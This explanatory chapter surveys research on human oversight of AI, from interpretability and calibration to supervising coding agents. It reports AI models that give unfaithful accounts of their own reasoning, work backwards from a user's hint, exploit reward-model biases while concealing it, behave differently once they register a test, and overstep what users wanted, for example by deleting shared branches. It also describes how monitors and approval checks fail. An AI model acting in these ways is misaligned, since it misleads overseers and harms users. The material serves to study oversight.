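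The model learned its method of addition separately from its explanation of it. Training adjusted the model's internal connections until its predictions were right, using whatever method worked. Its explanations imitate its training text, in which people describe carrying the 1.

The explanation is still useful for checking the answer, since anyone can follow the carrying method and confirm that the sum is 95. It misleads only about how the model got there, which matters if a supervisor uses it to predict where the model will fail. A person who can carry can add numbers of any length, one column at a time. An estimate and a last digit are enough for two-digit numbers if the estimate is within five of the answer, but for longer numbers the model needs another way to get the middle digits. A supervisor who believed the explanation could therefore misjudge the model's error boundary.

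The model also used arithmetic to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, though a reader would probably assume it had memorised the date. It combined the volume number with information about when the journal was founded and got 1995. The component for adding 6 and 9 was active during this prediction. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. A date calculated this way could be wrong for a journal that had skipped a year, but it would look just as convincing.

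### How researchers trace a calculation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into a prediction of the next word or part of a word. Its individual units are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated tasks. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* addresses this by training a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9.

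An attribution graph is a diagram of which features were active for one prompt and how strongly they influenced each other and the answer. Researchers delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they test it by changing activations in the real model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

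The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They assign some of its activity to "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they don't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt and not another. The addition example therefore shows that a model can give a false account of its own method, but not how often this happens. The model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024, and newer models may differ.

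### Reasoning backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A supervisor might expect these steps to be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt included a hint that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which looked plausible because the true value is about 0.76. According to the attribution graph, the model had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the hint, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new answer. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the hint was.

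Both pieces of reasoning looked like ordinary working, but the model did the calculation in only one of them. When it had to find the cosine without a hint, the graph showed no sign of a calculation either, although the method could have missed one.

The test was somewhat artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. They could not explain why the model used the hint at all. But a supervisor can repeat the most useful part of the test without access to the model's internals, by asking again with no suggested answer or with a different one. If the reasoning changes to match the suggestion, it is not evidence that the suggestion was right. Similarly, a doctor gets false confirmation when ordering a test raises a patient's sepsis score.

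### What a model can put into words

A newer study looks at which parts of a model's internal state it is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate an average:

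$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its state at the last layer and position $t'$, which is either $t$ or later. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first state affects the second. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts, so it reflects what a state generally leads the model to output rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

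In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When the researchers replaced the soccer component with a rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens can describe and the rest. The describable part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's describable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. A small part of the model's internal state therefore seems to control most of what it can report.

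The model can use information without putting it in this reportable part. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked about the time of the events. Something similar may have happened with the addition. If the two paths never reached the reportable part, the model would have had to base its explanation on something else, such as textbook descriptions.

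A model may also be able to report information that it leaves out of its answer. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" during the copying. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had registered that the situation was a test. Suppressing those words sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. A supervisor who saw only the model's good behaviour in such a test could expect it to behave better in real use than it would.

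The lens is approximate. Its basic form covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The researchers work for the company that makes the models, but the study has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that the report changed partly in response to their questions. A supervisor who asks a model about itself can learn about only part of what affects its answers, and whether the model is conscious makes little difference to this problem.

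### Confidence that does not reach the reader

A language model also computes how likely each possible answer is. Researchers often use the probability of the chosen answer as a measure of the model's confidence. Users don't normally see this number, so they have to judge the model's confidence from the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the two. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured calibration, or how well confidence matches the actual rate of being right, with the expected calibration error:

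$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The formula sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence. In each group $B_m$, it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are correct, that group's error is 0.3.

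People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people trusted the models too much. People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
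|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful evidence about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Uber's test car in Tempe had the same problem, because it never showed the safety driver the software's changing labels.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all three models, the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may learn to give long explanations because developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who tend to prefer detailed answers. They also suggest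 that once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with text that supports it.

They then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They had already shown participants explanations with low, medium and high confidence wording, so they kept only the ratings where wording and confidence agreed. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and when they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

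The questions may also have been harder for the models than everyday ones. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. Overconfidence may be smaller when a model is usually right.

### Hedges in words

Small differences in how a model words its confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between the last two could partly be chance. Still, a developer can't assume that people will treat "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" as equally confident.

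Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on a more realistic task. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

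| Participants' correct answers | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's overall accuracy, while impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. But on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI.

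The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Most participants nevertheless thought the system hedged because it had difficulty with a particular question, such as finding conflicting sources. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. The improvement must have come from people being more careful, which helps when half the answers are wrong.

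The same hedges could make people less accurate if the AI were right more often. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by about 4 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would stop helping once the AI was right about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis, but it shows why a hedge has to depend on real evidence of error.

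Answers without a hedge also affect people. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The group results are more mixed. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Frequent hedges may have made the first-person group suspicious of every answer, much as false alarms made students check a gauge while the alarm was silent. People in that group were also less willing to use the system again.

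### Warnings from internal activations

A hedge could depend on evidence of error if it came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Developers train one as follows:

1. They run the model on many questions and check which answers are wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the activations at a chosen layer and position.
3. They fit weights that separate the activations behind wrong answers from those behind right ones.
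4. They test the probe on new questions and choose a threshold for the warning.

The simplest probe computes a probability of error $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation, so the probe can run on every answer.

Some findings suggest that a model's activations contain the evidence needed to predict when its statements are false. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Azaria and Mitchell used a model's internal state to distinguish true statements from lies. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "can't answer the question" that are active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers switch them off. A probe could read these features to predict hallucinations, which are fluent but false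 statements.

But such a probe could fail for the same reason the model does, just as Tesla's visibility check may fail when the cameras do. Suppose a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous person. If the familiar name switches off the "can't answer" features, the model may invent an answer, and a probe that reads those features will give no warning.

False alarms are a problem even for a fairly good probe. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a probe separates right answers from wrong ones as well as GPT-4o mini's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78. Suppose also that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers. In 1,000 answers, the probe would flag about 21 of the 50 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so only 18% of its warnings would be correct. With an AUROC of 0.90,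 it would catch 35 errors, but still only 27% of its warnings would be correct.

A probe can also respond to what a text is about. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model to ignore a concept also activated it to some extent. A probe for deception might therefore raise an alarm when a user asks for a summary of a spy novel.

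Another experiment shows that an internal signal can contribute to a model's behaviour and still be useless as an alarm. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid mentioning this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing those biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. In one example, suppressing this and related features reduced irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42% of responses to 6%. An alarm based on the feature would have sounded in every chat, including harmless ones. The feature would be more useful for deciding whether to release the model than for deciding which answers to check.

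A probe can also fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained on medical questions might learn that errors are common in questions about rare diseases, and then be useless on legal questions, where that pattern doesn't exist, even though its scores would still look normal. Retraining the model can also change the activations the probe relies on, so developers need to retest the probe after each update, using questions like those users will ask.

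### Concepts without a word

The lens and the labelled features describe a model's internal state in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that these words are not enough, because machines may use concepts that people have no names for.

A feature's label can itself give a supervisor a false mental model. One of the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to law and government in Texas, but the short label omits law and government. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels very rough interpretations. In the model trained to exploit scoring biases, they also found several related features whose examples were hard to interpret. A warning that used the nearest familiar word for such a feature could lead the supervisor to check the wrong thing.

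People can understand a concept that they have no single word for. For example, "add something near 36 to something near 60" is clear, though no one word means this. The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from an earlier study of AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to be new to people, and presented them to four top grandmasters as example positions. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but are able to learn.

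Four players are a very small sample, and few supervisors know their field as well as a grandmaster knows chess. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor could learn a concept from examples even when nobody has found a good word for it. This fits with Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's argument, since people can lack a concept today and still learn it. Choosing which concepts to teach is harder, because nobody could learn 30 million features, and most would not help a supervisor predict when the model will be wrong.

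## Coding agents: why supervisors miss defects that no warning reports

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and test its own work, with little help from the person who assigned the task. That person has to supervise what the agent does as well as what it writes. They usually see five things:

- a plan, which describes what the agent intends to do
- a log of its commands, often with written reasoning
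- test results
- permission requests, which ask the supervisor to approve an action before the agent takes it
- a final summary of the work

A defect can get past all five. Only the tests compare the code with an outside standard, and they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the code is wrong in some other case, the supervisor sees a sensible plan, passing tests and a summary reporting success.

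### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people catch such defects. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six short functions with a coding agent, for jobs such as billing gym members and scheduling classes. Each person got two correct solutions, two with an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

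The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked, which they rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

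| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
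| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed close to 4. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Asking supervisors whether they were sure would therefore have been a poor way to find the bad code. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't.

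### The test that would have exposed the defect

The Conflicts function should merge two classes in the same room if their times overlap. The defective version also merges them if one starts exactly when the other ends, because it uses "less than or equal to" where it needs "less than". Here is what three possible tests would show:

| Class times | Correct code | Defective code |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 |
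| 9:00–10:00 and 10:15–11:00 | Two slots | Two slots |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Two slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. Someone who ran only the first two would have tested classes that overlap and classes that don't, and could reasonably think that covered every case.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect, across all six tasks:

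| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but more than half of the failures came from general checks that could not expose the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant said that when the tests and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

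A more specific test could still miss a defect. In the Billing task, the code treated refunds as cancellations, so a test with a cancelled charge would have given the right total. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero. This defect may have been easier to find than the one in merging overlapping classes, because refunds are an obvious part of the billing task, while the exact minute when a class ends is easy to overlook.

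After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 that came after an obvious defect and then a correct solution. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

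A system that monitors supervisors for inattention would have had little useful evidence. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish participants who fixed the defect from those who did not. Those who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an activity monitor could easily flag them as inattentive.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and most participants were intermediate programmers with nothing at stake. Professionals may check more carefully, but they also review far more code.

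### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work:

| Oversight work | Examples | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Writing standing instructions, listing forbidden actions | Developers know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control |
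| Planning with the agent | Drafting a plan, dividing the task into small pieces | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs and to put it into words |
| Monitoring during the task | Watching the log, stopping the agent | The agent's stated reasoning may not match its actions, and corrections midway often fail |
| Review afterwards | Reading the changes, running tests | The code is unfamiliar, and each correction means reviewing it again |

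Developers rarely monitored agents while they worked. They mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so it was easier to wait for the result. Some noticed problems only through indirect signs, such as an agent running for an unusually long time.

To save time in the final review, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
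- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Relying on a model's account of its work can fail because the account may not match what the model did. Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers, for example, did not match the method it had used. Anyone who relied on the supplied checks would have missed every silent defect in the experiment. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable unless both make the same mistake.

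Developers need some shortcuts, because checking everything would use up much of the time an agent saves them. One developer still read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents work freely on prototypes.

The interviews record what developers believe about agents and how they say they supervise them. They cannot show how often developers use these shortcuts, how many defects get through as a result, or whether developers work the way they describe. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and practices may have changed since the interviews in July and August 2025.

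### Permission requests as warnings

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a supervisor has to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. Permission requests deal with the actions. A bad action, such as deleting a database, can do harm before anyone reviews the code.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure.

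A request for approval that appears before every command is a very weak warning. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its positive predictive value is the share of commands that are dangerous. The supervisor learns nothing from the fact that a request has appeared, and has to judge the danger from the request's text.

The text of an approval request is usually one line containing the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This may not tell the supervisor what approving the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Its analysis of 290 reports linked 31 to uninformative requests and another 80 to users who had approved all actions in advance.

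Even a clear command can have different consequences in different places. Uploading code with `git push` is routine when the repository is private to the team, but can leak company secrets when it is public. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An agent asking for approval should tell the user whose branches the command would delete and whether anyone could restore them.

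In a coding study, Anthropic measured how well 1,053 paid testers caught dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative called auto mode. But the drop during longer sessions is what one would expect if repeated harmless requests teach people to approve without reading.

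### Replacing the request with an automatic check

In auto mode, a separate model decides whether to block an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence it. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026.

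The check did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct. A person would find so many false alarms annoying, but here a false block usually just makes the agent try another way.

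Anthropic also reports less harm in auto mode during real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

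Auto mode would not have helped with the silent defects, because it lets agents edit files within a project without a check. An edit that makes the Conflicts function merge the wrong classes is permitted, and nothing about it looks dangerous.

### AI supervisors that interrupt other agents

An AI supervisor could also look for mistakes in the work itself. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office where AI agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records. Before each action that the agent could not undo, such as sending a refund, a supervisor model could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once and was not told whether the agent would fail.

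The researchers then restored the simulation to that point and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its original one. For each run in which the supervisor intervened, the score was:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{original}}) - 5$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{original}}$ are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the new action and with the original. If the agent succeeded in all five attempts with the new action and in one of five with the original, the supervisor scored 75. The formula subtracts the original success rate because some agents recover without help, and it deducts five points for interrupting. A supervisor that did not intervene scored zero.

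Five supervisors each watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Average score | Gain on failing runs, in points | Interventions in failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
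| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but often chose an action that did not rescue them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 30.6 points when it had to intervene live, and by 45.2 points when the researchers showed it the whole run afterwards and told it that the agent had failed. When live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or record, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference, but GPT-6.1 Sol's result is a reason not to choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

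DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two best supervisors, even though it had also produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Sharing a model with the agent did not stop it from catching the agent's mistakes in this test, which is encouraging for people who want to use one copy of a model to check another.

The false-alarm rates would matter more in ordinary use, where failures should be much rarer than the 71% of runs seen here. If 5% of runs were failing and the supervisors behaved the same way, about 14% of GPT-6 Luna's interventions and just under 40% of Gemini's would be in runs that needed one. These estimates are rough because each false-alarm rate comes from only 25 runs. False alarms did little damage in the simulation because the agents usually completed the task anyway.

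Canale and Soulis did not test coding. The supervisors in their study had natural moments to intervene, because a refund or an email is a distinct action that the agent can't undo. In coding, a mistake can occur in any edit and cause no trouble until much later.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers build and deploy agents makes human oversight worse. Their argument has four steps:

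1. Agents produce plans, logs and requests faster than people can assess them.
2. People respond by approving quickly and relying on shortcuts.
3. As agents do more of the work, people lose the skill and awareness they need to notice mistakes.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

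They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", and present it as a modern form of Bainbridge's irony.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Developers described the shortcuts themselves, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. Neither finding shows a lasting loss of skill, because a tired tester may recover after a break.

The third step has less support. Skill clearly matters, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57% in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not follow anyone over time. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reports from users and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but these are indirect evidence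 about reviewing code.

Some users seem to shift their attention rather than lose it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a plan just to change the approach, so the figures don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that people still exercise judgement when a request contains something to judge.

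The fourth step is a plausible risk, though none of these studies tests it. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a developer who trained an agent on such approvals would reward it for most of its dangerous commands.

Auto mode complicates the argument because it involves people less, yet it caught far more dangerous commands than they did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for matters that don't need human judgement, so that people can save their attention for those that do. But auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and a person who has been doing something else may then have little idea what the agent was trying to do.

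They also recommend regular work without AI, breaks, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors still catch them. Planting errors has the clearest support here, because in both experiments it exposed failures that the participants' confidence or continued activity would have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors this way is also workplace surveillance.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents, unlike search engines, take actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The improvement in the second round of the silent-defect experiment gives the objection some support, but those participants had just seen how their earlier solutions had performed. At work, a supervisor who misses a silent defect may not find out for months,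 if at all, and so has no reason to check differently next time.

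## Experiments on learning where an AI system fails

People who supervise coding agents often don't find out for months whether they were right to accept a piece of work. In a laboratory, researchers can give people feedback immediately after each decision, so they can test whether people can learn a system's error boundary and which kinds of boundary are easiest to learn.

### The Marvin game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked workers recruited online to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. Each round of the game had four steps:

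1. An object appeared, with visible features such as its colour, shape and size.
2. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective.
3. The worker either accepted the recommendation or pressed a "compute" button, which gave the right answer.
4. The worker saw the result and the payment.

Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing "compute". The researchers had generated the rule for defective objects at random, so the workers weren't meant to become good inspectors and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

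If Marvin is right about an object with probability $p$, accepting pays off on average when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.8$$

A worker who knew that Marvin was right 80% of the time, but not where it failed, would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every recommendation. Knowing which 20% were wrong would allow the worker to earn 4 cents on each of the rest.

Workers learned during the game, and on average their decisions moved closer to the best possible ones. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker whose Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, but then made a mistake on small blue ones, and later on a red one again. She began to act as if colour didn't matter only after about 45 objects. Until then, her partly correct mental model helped her avoid some losses but not others.

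### Three properties that affect learning

Parsimony is how simple the error boundary is to describe. "Marvin fails on red squares" is more parsimonious than "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles", and workers earned more with the single rule. However, a shorter description was not always better if it covered more failures. Adding a condition to a single rule, so that Marvin failed only on small red circles instead of all small circles, tended to raise earnings. Bansal and colleagues explain that the added condition makes the errors more specific.

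Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Workers generally earned less when they saw more features, partly because more features allow more possible rules. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules of the form "red and square", and five allow 40.

Stochasticity is how unreliably the boundary separates errors from correct answers. If a hospital's model always fails for young patients with low blood pressure and never for anyone else, its boundary is not stochastic. If it gets 10% of those young patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic. The researchers tested four versions:

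| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Average gain from accepting the others | Did workers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly at all |

In the last version, only about half the workers made the best choice, even late in the game. The third column, which is derived from the payments, suggests that confusion may not have been the only reason. A worker who understood the rule would gain only a cent per object by trusting Marvin on objects outside it, and one unexpected error would cancel out four successes, so pressing "compute" every time would have been reasonable.

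The boundary between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong can look random to a supervisor even when the system is consistent. The system may use information the supervisor doesn't have, so it can fail on only one of two cases that look identical to the supervisor.

The game was easier than most real supervision. Workers got feedback on every object and could always get the right answer with one click, whereas a doctor who overrides a model may be wrong herself. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. The results are better evidence about which boundaries are easier to learn than about how many people would learn them. Few other studies have made this comparison, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper published by the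 Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

### When an update moves the boundary

In an earlier study, which *Beyond Accuracy* summarises, Bansal and colleagues confirmed that a more accurate update can hurt the combined performance of person and system if it fails on cases that users have learned to trust. They measured the risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

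$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}$$

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88, but on only 70 of the original 80:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
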